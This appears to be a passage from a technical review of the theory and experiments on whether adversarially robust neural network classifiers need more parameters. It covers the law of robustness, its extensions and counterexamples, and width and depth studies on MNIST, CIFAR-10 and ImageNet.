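The agreement is also weaker than it looks. The law predicts a minimum network size, yet networks with 200,000 parameters, a fifth of the low end of the prediction, were already about 90% robust. The constants that the law omits could easily explain a factor of five, but they could also explain many other results. The formal theorem gives some of these constants explicitly. For data in ten clusters and a 95% chance that the bound holds, it requires more than 700,000 training points, so neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 is large enough. This requirement probably reflects a loose proof rather than a real threshold.

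They make a bolder prediction for ImageNet. They count 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each, and assume that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. Under the law, a robust network would then need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks already trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They raise the "tantalizing possibility" that the small size of these networks was the only reason there were no robust ImageNet classifiers.

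This prediction implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. One of the sources that Bubeck and Sellke cite for MNIST's effective dimension also gives an estimate for ImageNet, of only about 40. That would lower the minimum to about 560 million parameters, which some networks at the time may already have had. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows well.

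### Getting a small network from a large one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The law still applies to the student because it covers every function that the student's architecture can represent, no matter how training found it. If the student fits the noisy labels below the noise level, the law's lower bound on L holds even if the teacher is robust and smooth.

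A large network could also help by determining which weights the small one has. Suppose only s of the large network's p weights may be nonzero. There are at most p^s ways to choose them, so log M grows from about s to about s·log p. Increasing p from a million to a billion raises log p from 13.8 to 20.7, which lowers the bound on L by less than 20%. To reduce the required s by a factor of 100, log p would have to be about 100 times larger. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation gets around the law only if the large network is exponentially large. According to Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), Kumar, Luo and Sellke later extended the law to sparse networks. Their parameter count includes the information that the choice of weights carries about the training data.

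This corollary applies only to a student that fits the noise in the labels. A student that learns from its teacher's outputs may well not fit that noise, because those outputs can be less noisy than the original labels. A small, robust distilled network is therefore not a counterexample to the law.

### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody has shown that real images satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and requires only that the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, in any norm. Its lower bound on L is of order √(n/p), without the factor of d.

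For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, √(n/p) is about 0.04. This lower bound on L rules out nothing, because any function that outputs both +1 and −1 within such a ball has an L of at least 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough for general data, and point out that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Their theorem is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A bound for all data must also hold for the easiest data, so it can be much too low for images. Whether images require the extra factor of d depends on how strongly smooth functions of them concentrate, which is closely related to their effective dimension, which is uncertain.

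Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for networks of any size, because if a bounded space contains enough points, some with conflicting labels must be close together. This effect matters only if the dimension is very low or the dataset is enormous. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the effect is negligible.

Peter studies a case in between, log-concave distributions. These have a single hump and tails that fall at least exponentially. One example is the Laplace distribution, whose tails are too heavy for isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke had noted that their method gives a weaker bound for such data, of order n√d/p. Peter proves that the original √(nd/p) still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. (For some log-concave data the bound may be lower by a factor of √log d, which a recent proof of the KLS conjecture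 removes.)

The condition on p excludes the most interesting case, because when d is large, a constant L would require nd parameters, far more than 61n. For networks beyond the limit, the guaranteed bound falls faster and reaches a constant at about n√d parameters instead of nd. Peter constructs log-concave data for which this weakening is real once p is extremely large compared with n. So even for fairly well-behaved data, smoothness need not always require d times as many parameters.

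### Other losses and classifiers with jumps

The original proof uses squared error, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, noticed that the proof relies mainly on the fact that the best prediction under squared error is the average label for the given input. The same is true of all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They prove the law for the whole family and for networks with K outputs. Their general bound is weaker by a factor of about K, but they obtain a stronger one for cross-entropy.

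A more serious problem is that L is a rather poor measure of a classifier's robustness. Rescaling all the scores changes L but none of the labels. L is also the steepest slope anywhere, including where there are no images. Bubeck and Sellke mention that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. A large L therefore doesn't show that typical images are easy to attack.

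*The Price of Robustness* replaces L with class stability, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in its class can reach on new data, its class stability is at most about √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. When p is about n, the average distance to the boundary is at most about 1/√d. For this distance to be constant, p must be about nd. The result also covers discontinuous classifiers, such as quantized networks, whose weights or outputs can take only a few values.

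The same paper reports experiments on networks trained without adversarial examples, including fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. All reached at least 99% training accuracy. The experiments then used ℓ2 attacks to estimate how far each image was from the decision boundary. Stability generally rose with width, except in the MNIST networks with unequal training times. It also generally rose with width in MNIST networks whose units switch abruptly between two values.

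On CIFAR-10 the rise in stability levelled off. The paper attributes this to a limit on how far inputs can be from even an ideal classifier's decision boundary. But test accuracy was only about 50%, so the explanation works only if "ideal" means the best network of this type. The theorem doesn't explain the levelling off either, because the widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd.

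On artificial Gaussian data with large variance, the trend did not hold, and the widest networks became less stable. The paper links this to weaker concentration, which would fit the theory. The experiments are decent evidence that wider ordinary networks tend to be more stable, but they don't test the theorem closely, because it sets only an upper limit on stability. Wide networks could be more stable for other reasons.

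### Very large weights

The law can fail without a limit on the parameters, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode an entire list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network in which one adjustable parameter selects among 2^(2^d) functions. With high probability, one of these functions fits at least three quarters of the random labels, and its L is at most of order d^(3/2), even if n is exponentially large in d. With one parameter, the law would require an L of about √(nd).

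The counterexample has little practical importance. Its activation function is so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke can't describe it explicitly, and its parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d). Real networks store their parameters with limited precision, so they form a finite class and the simple version of the proof applies.

The original conjecture allowed weights of any size and remained open for two-layer networks until July 2026. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved it up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and all other piecewise-linear activations.

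The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface. If two units bend it along the same surface, we can merge them into one, even if their weights are enormous and opposite. Units with different surfaces can't cancel each other, because at almost any point on one surface all the other units are linear. The slope therefore jumps there by exactly the merged unit's weight. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can't jump by more than 2L, so every merged weight is at most 2L. (On a sphere, the limit also depends on where the surface cuts the sphere.) With the weights bounded, a grid argument works again.

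Shmalo's proof doesn't extend to smooth activations such as tanh, which have no sharp bend to limit the size of the weights. For example, subtracting two almost identical tanh units and dividing the result by the tiny difference between their parameters gives a function with gentle slopes but enormous weights. For general activations, the conjecture is still open at most widths.

### When enough parameters are not enough

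The law gives a minimum size, but a network that is large enough may still not be robust. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) show this with two simplified models of training. They measure a trained model's sensitivity at a new input, which is the length of the input times the length of the model's gradient at that input. A model counts as robust if its sensitivity stays constant as the dataset and the dimension grow.

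The first is the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and whose output weights alone are trained. Bombari and colleagues prove that its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), no matter how many units it has. The result assumes that n is smaller than about d^(3/2) and that the activation has a nonzero average slope, as tanh does. The bound grows slowly, since n^(1/6) is only about 6 for 50,000 points.

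The second is the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by assuming its output changes linearly as the weights move from their initial values. Here the first layer can adapt a little. If the activation is even (it gives the same output for t and −t), the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p). This matches the law, so about nd parameters are both necessary and sufficient.

In their experiments with random features, sensitivity was much higher with tanh than with the even function x², both on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two networks of the same size can thus differ a lot in robustness because of their activation function or which layers are trained.

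### Noise, early stopping and new data

The least realistic part of the law may be the requirement to fit noise. If the labels contain no noise, there is no general lower bound, because a small class of functions may contain a smooth one that gets every label right. Real datasets do contain wrong labels, and Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3% in widely used ones. For two label classes with random errors, this makes σ² about 0.13.

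A network that fits all the labels exactly has γ = σ², so the lower bound on L becomes σ√(nd/p). The number of parameters required for a constant L then falls from nd to about 0.13nd. For CIFAR-10, where nd is 154 million, this would be about 20 million parameters, fewer than WideResNet-28-10 has.

Training can also stop before the network fits the noise, in which case the law doesn't apply. Bubeck and Sellke suggest this and see support for it in the work of Rice and colleagues, whose networks reached their highest robust accuracy well before the end of training. If large networks are still more robust than small ones when all of them stop training before fitting the noise, the law can't explain the difference.

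The law is also about the training data, while users care about robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a network with low robust error on new data also has a low training error and a small L, but they call the relationship between the three a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a connection that is partly discouraging. An attacker who can move an input by a distance r can change the output by at most Lr. If the ordinary training error is R, the robust training error is therefore at most (√R + Lr)². On new data, no function can have an expected error below σ². The gap between robust error on new data and on training data is then at least

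$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{R}+Lr\right)^2$$

For example, suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, so that σ² = 0.36, and a function with L = 2 fits them all exactly. With an attack radius of 0.1, the gap is at least 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. With L = 1, it is at least 0.35. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can predict random mistakes in new labels. But a network that uses its extra parameters to fit the noise more smoothly has a lower robust error on the training data, while its error on new data stays at 0.36 or more.

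## Proofs about robust accuracy on new data

A network can fit its training set robustly and still do badly on new images, as Schmidt and colleagues' network did. Classifying new images robustly may take a larger network than classifying the training images robustly.

If the classes are well separated, as Yang and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, a robust classifier for new images exists. Li and colleagues construct one that gives each input the label of the closer class. If the classes are at least s apart, changing an image by less than s/2 does not alter its label. But this classifier uses the distance to every possible image of each class, and a network has to reproduce it with a limited number of parameters.

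### A task that defeats every linear classifier

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which accuracy is easy for a simple model but robustness is not. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate of the input independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5.

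Suppose there are 100,000 coordinates. Each coordinate alone predicts the label barely better than a guess, but the sign of their sum is almost always right. For the label +1, the sum averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316. Random noise of up to 0.5 per coordinate typically moves the sum by only about 91, because the changes mostly cancel out. But an attacker who lowers every coordinate by just 0.03 lowers the sum by 3,000, which nearly always flips the predicted label.

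Weighting the coordinates differently doesn't help. The attacker moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Before the attack, the score averages at most 0.02 times that sum. Nakkiran's proof implies that every linear classifier gets at least about 11% of inputs wrong under this attack.

A robust classifier rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them. A value that the attacker has lowered from 1 to 0.5 goes back to 1, so the attack has no effect.

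Linear classifiers have a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness on Nakkiran's task. A classifier that uses one coordinate has 51% accuracy with or without the attack. As it adds up more coordinates, its clean accuracy approaches 100% and its robust accuracy approaches 0%. This tradeoff comes from the model class, and rounding removes it. Tsipras and colleagues had described a different task, on which no classifier is both accurate and robust. Nakkiran suggests that the tradeoff seen in practice may also come from the model class.

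The robust network here needs only a few times as many parameters as the linear classifier, because two ReLU units can round one coordinate. The function ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1 equals 1 when x ≥ 0.5 and −1 when x ≤ −0.5. Like the picture of points and boxes, this example is therefore limited to comparing a linear model with a slightly more flexible one.

### An exponentially large gap

Nakkiran's second task makes the gap much larger. It uses a string of random bits z and a function g that maps each string to 0 or 1 and is extremely hard to compute. The input is z and one extra number, εg(z), and the label is g(z). An ordinary classifier can always get the label right by reading it off the extra number. An attacker with radius ε can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z.

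A random function is hard enough. If z has 50 bits, a table of labels for all 2⁵⁰ possible strings would fill about 35 trillion 32-bit parameters. Nakkiran's theorem also covers approximate answers. For a suitable g, any classifier that runs in less than exponential time is barely more accurate than a coin flip under attack. Small networks run quickly, so the theorem rules out small robust networks.

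In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) build similar tasks from hard functions and error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a message can be recovered after some bits change.

Nakkiran considers data built on a random function unlikely in nature and suggests a milder version, in which g only has to be too hard for networks of a particular size. The more realistic part is the extra number, a feature that predicts the label well but that a small change destroys. A classifier that can't rely on this feature has to solve the underlying problem, and nobody knows how much more capacity that takes for images.

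### An exponential bound for linearly separable classes

Li and colleagues prove an exponential bound for classes that look easy, because they are well separated and a flat surface divides them. In d dimensions, some such classes are at least s apart, yet every ReLU network with fewer than about

$$(1/s)^{(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant on new data. This is true even if the attacker's radius is a tiny fraction of s. Without an attacker, a linear classifier makes no mistakes on these classes, and an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly perfect one.

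With s = 0.1, the proof works roughly like this:

1. Place a grid of points on a flat sheet, 0.1 apart. In three dimensions there are about 10 × 10 = 100 points, and in d dimensions about 10^(d−1).
2. Label the points plus or minus in any pattern. Raise the plus points slightly above the sheet and lower the minus points slightly below it. The sheet now separates the classes, and the points are still at least 0.1 apart.
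3. The attacker pushes each point back onto the sheet. A robust classifier must therefore know the label from the point's position on the grid.
4. Suppose that for every pattern, some network with M parameters is robust. Together, these networks can label the grid points in every possible way. Li and colleagues fit them all into one architecture with about M³ parameters, whose VC dimension is at most about M⁶. This must be at least 10^(d−1), so M is at least about 10^((d−1)/6).

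In 61 dimensions, this is already 10 billion parameters, ignoring constants. Allowing some mistakes doesn't reduce this number much. If the networks get 90% of the grid points right for every pattern, the VC dimension is still at least 5% of the number of points, by a counting argument.

The theorem shows that some patterns require a robust classifier to have this many parameters. Most patterns do, since there are far more patterns than small networks. But if the label depends only on whether a point's first grid coordinate is odd or even, a zigzag function with about ten bends is enough in any number of dimensions. We can't tell from the theorem which kind of pattern real images resemble. Handwritten digits are probably far from the worst case, since Mądry and colleagues trained fairly small MNIST networks that were robust.

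The hard patterns are also impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In a random pattern, the labels of 50,000 grid points give no information about the labels of the others, so a network of any size would do no better than chance on nearly every new point under attack. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because of their limited expressive power. Their theorem is weak evidence for this, because in its hard cases a lack of data would cause the same failure.

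### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Since real images probably have a low effective dimension, Li and colleagues also study data on a k-dimensional surface. They prove that the worst-case network size is then exponential in k instead of d. Their lower bound is about

$$\left(s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

parameters. Their upper bound is also exponential, with an exponent of order k log d. It assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, which real attacks generally don't.

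Ignoring constants, the lower bound is above 1 only if k is greater than s²d. For CIFAR-10, where the smallest class distance (s) is 0.212 and the number of dimensions (d) is 3,072, k would have to be above 138. The earlier estimates of k are far lower, at about 10 for MNIST and 40 for ImageNet. If k is similar for CIFAR-10, the bound does not constrain the network.

### When more parameters hurt

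In some settings, extra parameters make a model less robust on new data. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies adversarial training of a random features model, whose first layer is random and fixed. The correct output is a linear function of a Gaussian input, plus noise. The paper derives an exact formula for the error under an ℓ2 attack when the numbers of units, training points and dimensions grow in proportion. Simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 training points closely match the formula.

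Without an attacker, the error is lowest with infinitely many units. With an attack radius of up to 0.5 and no noise, the best network has more units than training points, and the error rises if the network grows beyond its best size. In one setting with a radius of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 training points per dimension, the error rises with network size over the whole range. With a radius of 1, the error rises and then falls as the network grows, but never drops below that of a model that always predicts zero.

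This last result is less surprising given that such a strong attacker leaves little room to improve on always predicting zero. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 if there is no noise, and even the true linear function, scaled down by half to reduce the attack's effect, has an error of about 0.90.

The results disprove the idea that more parameters always help, but image classifiers differ from this model in two ways. The correct function in this model is linear, so being able to represent complicated functions doesn't help the network. The model's first layer also can't adapt, and Bombari and colleagues showed that random features stay sensitive no matter how many units there are. The results don't contradict the law of robustness, which concerns models that fit noisy data. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a smaller model can have a low Lipschitz constant if it doesn't fit the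 data perfectly.

Extra capacity can also do harm by letting a network fit wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that fitting wrong labels makes new inputs vulnerable, whatever the classifier's size. Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common small balls, each with a single true class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training points, there is at least a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled point. A classifier that fits all the labels then has an adversarial example within one ball's diameter of every new input.

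Adversarially trained networks fit fewer of the noisy labels in their training data. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

### Complicated boundaries and simple tasks

Sanyal and colleagues also question whether a robust boundary that looks complicated requires a more complex classifier. In their example, one class sits at the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A straight line can separate them, but any such line passes within about 0.35 of some point. A more robust rule is to round both coordinates to whole numbers and check whether their sum is even or odd. This protects every point against any change smaller than 0.5, the largest margin possible.

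The boundary of this rule looks like a checkerboard, but its class has a VC dimension one lower than that of straight lines, so a complicated boundary doesn't imply a high VC dimension. Even with a low VC dimension, the rule may require a large network, because a ReLU network has no built-in rounding or even-odd test and has to build the boundary from many linear pieces. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the choice of representation matters, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of parameter counts across architectures.

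In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found that networks were more robust when the task had fewer classes. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, merging some of the ten classes. For a fair comparison, they counted only attacks that moved an image into or out of one chosen class. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but networks trained on four or two classes were clearly more robust.

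"Simple" here describes the task, since the networks were almost the same size. The result is compatible with a capacity explanation, because a network with fewer boundaries to learn can use more of its capacity on each one. Qian and colleagues also combined ten two-class networks into a ten-class classifier. Its robust accuracy against 20 PGD steps at 8/255 was 44.4%, compared with 43.2% for a single ResNet-18. But the combined classifier has about ten times as many parameters, so this small gain is not evidence that smaller models are more robust.

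Sanyal and colleagues found that training on finer labels can make a network more robust. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and added up its scores within each broader category. This network was more robust at every radius tested than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the broader categories. Sanyal and colleagues used ordinary training and grouped related classes, whereas Qian and colleagues used adversarial training and merged arbitrary ones. The number of classes alone therefore doesn't determine how robust a network will be.

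### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A small robust classifier may also exist without any feasible way to find it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) construct such a task. Along a few secret directions, the values of each class cluster at regular intervals, and the clusters of one class lie between those of the other. In all other directions, both classes follow the same bell curve. The clustered distributions also match the bell curve's mean, variance and many higher moments, so most statistics look the same for both classes unless they involve the secret directions. One extra coordinate reveals the label, but the attacker can erase it.

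Someone who knows the k secret directions can classify robustly with a fairly small network, since storing them takes only kd numbers. A training set of about d examples is enough to identify the directions by searching through exponentially many possibilities. But algorithms that learn only from averages over the data need exponentially many of these averages. Most common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, learn this way.

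A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extends the hardness result to all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. Each input is a flag bit followed by a string, which comes from a pseudorandom generator if the flag is 0 and is truly random if the flag is 1. The attacker can reset the flag, and then only someone with a secret key can tell the strings apart efficiently.

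Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the known efficient classifier can handle only a fixed number of changed bits, even with the key. They used error-correcting codes to build tasks for which an efficient classifier works even when an eighth of the bits are changed, but is infeasible to learn.

Image classification seems unlikely to be hard in this way. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task that is would provide one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and are a basis of cryptography. They would be very surprised to get such functions from natural images, so they suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can probably find it. Their argument uses a strict definition of hardness, in which a single attack must defeat every efficiently learned classifier. It also counts any polynomial running time as efficient, so it doesn't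 show whether a robust network needs ten times as many parameters.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) shows that robustness adds little computation when the data are Gaussian. The result concerns classifiers for which an input lies within r of the boundary with probability at most Kr. For small r, the paper's algorithm finds a robust classifier whose error is at most α above the best in this class, in time about d^(K²/α²). This matches a lower bound for learning without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The running times are enormous with or without robustness, since the exponent is about 100 for K = 1 and α = 0.1. The result does not apply to the comb task, because its data are not Gaussian.

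### Small classifiers that only larger ones can replace

Between these extremes, a learning method may succeed only if it can return a larger classifier than the smallest robust one. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can happen even in a class with a VC dimension of 1. The class contains a robust classifier, but no learning method that must choose from the class can reliably find one.

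In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more training examples than ordinary learning if the method may choose a classifier outside the class. Their method fits many classifiers robustly, each to a random selection of about half the examples, and takes a majority vote. They suggest that the vote may be a form of overparameterization, because it combines many small models into a larger one, but they don't prove that the two are equivalent.

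*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result about ordinary accuracy. It describes data for which a small two-layer network can be 99% accurate. With enough training data, however, every network of the same width that minimizes the training loss is very likely to be at most 60% accurate, because fitting a few outliers lowers its accuracy elsewhere. Sufficiently wide networks avoid this problem.

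### How to tell the explanations apart

Pruning can separate the impossibility claim from the training claim, and it also helps to tell whether robust learning is computationally infeasible:

| Explanation | Training a large network | Shrinking it |
|---|---|---|
| No small robust network exists | Can work | Fails |
| Small robust networks exist, but finding a robust network of any size is infeasible | Fails | Nothing robust to shrink |
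| Small robust networks exist, but training finds only large ones | Works | Can work |

In the cryptographic tasks, large networks fail too, because extra parameters don't help find the secret key. On CIFAR-10, large networks become fairly robust, so it is feasible to find a network with the robust accuracy these networks have reached. This leaves open whether shrinking such a network preserves its robustness.

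## Experiments that vary width, depth and architecture

The idea that robust classifiers need more capacity comes mainly from experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2017, although they mention that other researchers had noticed the effect earlier on ImageNet. They trained networks of several sizes on ordinary images, on images attacked with a single gradient step, and on images attacked with PGD.

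Larger networks usually classify unaltered images better too. To support the idea that robust classifiers need more capacity, these experiments have to show that extra size improves robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

### Very small networks for digits

The smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units. Mądry and colleagues doubled the numbers of filters and units four times, so the largest network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

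Nearly all the parameters are in the fully connected layer. If the convolutions preserve the image size and the two pooling steps reduce it from 28 to 14 and then 7 pixels across, this layer has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 = 12,544 weights in the smallest network. Each doubling multiplies the number by four, so the third network has about 200,000 and the largest 3.2 million. The jump in robust accuracy that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law comes at about 200,000 parameters, when the network grows from 4 and 8 filters to 8 and 16.

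Small networks trained on ordinary digits classify them accurately, but after PGD training they give every digit the same label. The loss function helps explain why. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A network that classifies half of the attacked digits perfectly, but gives the correct digit a probability of only 1% on the other half, has an average loss of half of ln 100, which also equals ln 10. A network therefore does better than ignoring the input only if its loss under attack is below 2.3.

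The collapse may be a failure of training rather than a limit on what a small network can represent. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had learned to threshold the pixels, much like the rounding in Nakkiran's example. An attacked black pixel is at most 0.3 and an attacked white pixel is at least 0.7, so two ReLU filters are again enough to restore both. The smallest network has two filters in its first layer, so it could remove most of the attack, except on the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. But it would have no filters left in that layer for anything else, so it is unclear how well it could then recognize the digits.

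### A network ten times as wide

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the narrow network and then the wide one, at a radius of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under one gradient step | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% → 95.2% | 27.5% → 32.7% | 0.8% → 3.5% |
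| Attacked with one step | 87.4% → 90.3% | 90.9% → 95.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 79.4% → 87.3% | 51.7% → 56.1% | 43.7% → 45.8% |

Training against a single gradient step gave no protection against PGD at either width. The networks were even more accurate on images attacked with a single step than on clean ones, because the attack produces such a limited set of changes that a network can learn to recognize them. Extra width raised accuracy on these attacked images further.

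With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1, less than the 2.5 points it added to clean accuracy with ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 half of the original experiment therefore doesn't show that size matters more for robustness than for clean accuracy.

Width had its clearest effect on the training images. The average loss on attacked training images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which correspond to giving the correct class a probability of about 33% and 98%. The narrow network couldn't fit these images and the wide one fitted them almost perfectly, but very little of this improvement carried over to test images.

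Robust overfitting is probably part of the reason. It lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' wide network by about 8 points. The narrow network probably overfitted much less, since it never fitted its training images well. With early stopping, the benefit of width might have been several points larger.

### Up to 638 layers on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested depth on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They started with ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network, and added blocks until it had 638 layers. They trained every network on attacked images only. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and had 2,000 PGD steps to make the network choose one randomly selected wrong class. This attack is easier to resist than the usual kind, which can aim for any wrong class, so the results look better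 than they would under the usual attack.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

With adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With ordinary training, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, from 78.9%, and further layers added almost nothing. This is the best evidence among these experiments that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training. Ordinary networks have less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since the extra layers removed about 4% of the adversarially trained network's errors under attack and only about 2% of the ordinary network's errors.

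Over the whole range of depths, the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks rose by 5.1 points and their robust accuracy by 4.5. The paper's text gives a slightly higher clean accuracy for the deepest network than its table does. Depth seems to help with whatever makes adversarial training difficult, and the benefit extends to clean images. Xie and Yuille suggest that attacked images are more varied than clean ones, so even a 152-layer network underfits them.

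Xie and Yuille found that two changes to training together raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy nearly as much as making the network four times as deep. The first involved batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images. During training these statistics come from the current batch, but at test time the network uses stored averages. Switching to the stored averages for the last ten passes through the data raised robust accuracy by 3 points. Halving the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 added another 1.1 points.

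The number of attack steps used in testing mattered even more. A ResNet-152 trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images had 56.2% accuracy against ten PGD steps, compared with 52.5% for one trained only on attacked images. Against 2,000 steps, the first network's accuracy fell to 20.9% and the second's to 39.2%. A comparison of network sizes that relies on a short attack could also rank the networks wrongly.

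### Width and depth on a grid

Widening or deepening a network changes its parameter count, computation and shape together. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, separated some of these effects by training WideResNets with four depths and three widths on CIFAR-10. They trained each network twice, used separate validation images to decide when to stop, and kept the run that scored higher on those images. Their final test combined two versions of PGD from AutoAttack with a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

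The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, first with CIFAR-10 alone and then with 500,000 additional images:

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

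From the smallest network to the largest, the number of parameters rises about sevenfold, from 36 million to roughly 260 million. Without the additional images, robust and clean accuracy both rise by 2.4 points. With them, robust accuracy rises by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 1.2. The smaller gain in clean accuracy still removes a larger share of the remaining errors, because the smallest network already classified 91% of unaltered images correctly. The additional images raised the smallest network's robust accuracy by 7.6 points, about three times as much as the extra parameters did.

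Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little. Ten runs of the smallest network gave a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%, and in one row the network with width 15 is slightly less robust than the one with width 10. But the overall trend holds for both sets of training data.

The most informative comparison is between WideResNet-46-15 and WideResNet-28-20, which have nearly the same number of parameters (about 147 million), perform nearly the same amount of arithmetic, and took about five hours each to train. The deeper network, WideResNet-46-15, was more robust by 0.96 points when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 points with additional images, while clean accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points. These gains are small but larger than the usual variation between runs, and the parameter count can't explain them.

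### Longer training and wider networks

Training for longer and widening a network both let it fit its training images more closely, but Rice and colleagues found that they have opposite effects on robust accuracy. They trained WideResNets of various widths against PGD on CIFAR-10, and recorded each network's best robust accuracy during training and its robust accuracy at the end. At every width, the final accuracy was clearly worse than the best, but the best accuracy kept improving as the networks became wider.

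The final robust error followed double descent, a pattern in which test error first rises and then falls again as networks grow. This also happens in ordinary training, where the peak tends to be near the size at which a network can barely fit its training data. A common explanation is that the function such a network learns has to bend sharply to pass through every point, while a larger network can fit the same points more smoothly. The law of robustness relies on a similar idea. Rice and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that robust overfitting does not mean a network is too wide.

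A comparison of network sizes can depend on when training stops. Rice and colleagues also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on a clean image and its attacked version. With the standard short training schedule for TRADES, a PreActResNet-18 did not overfit, but a larger WideResNet did. Comparing only the final networks would therefore understate the benefit of size.

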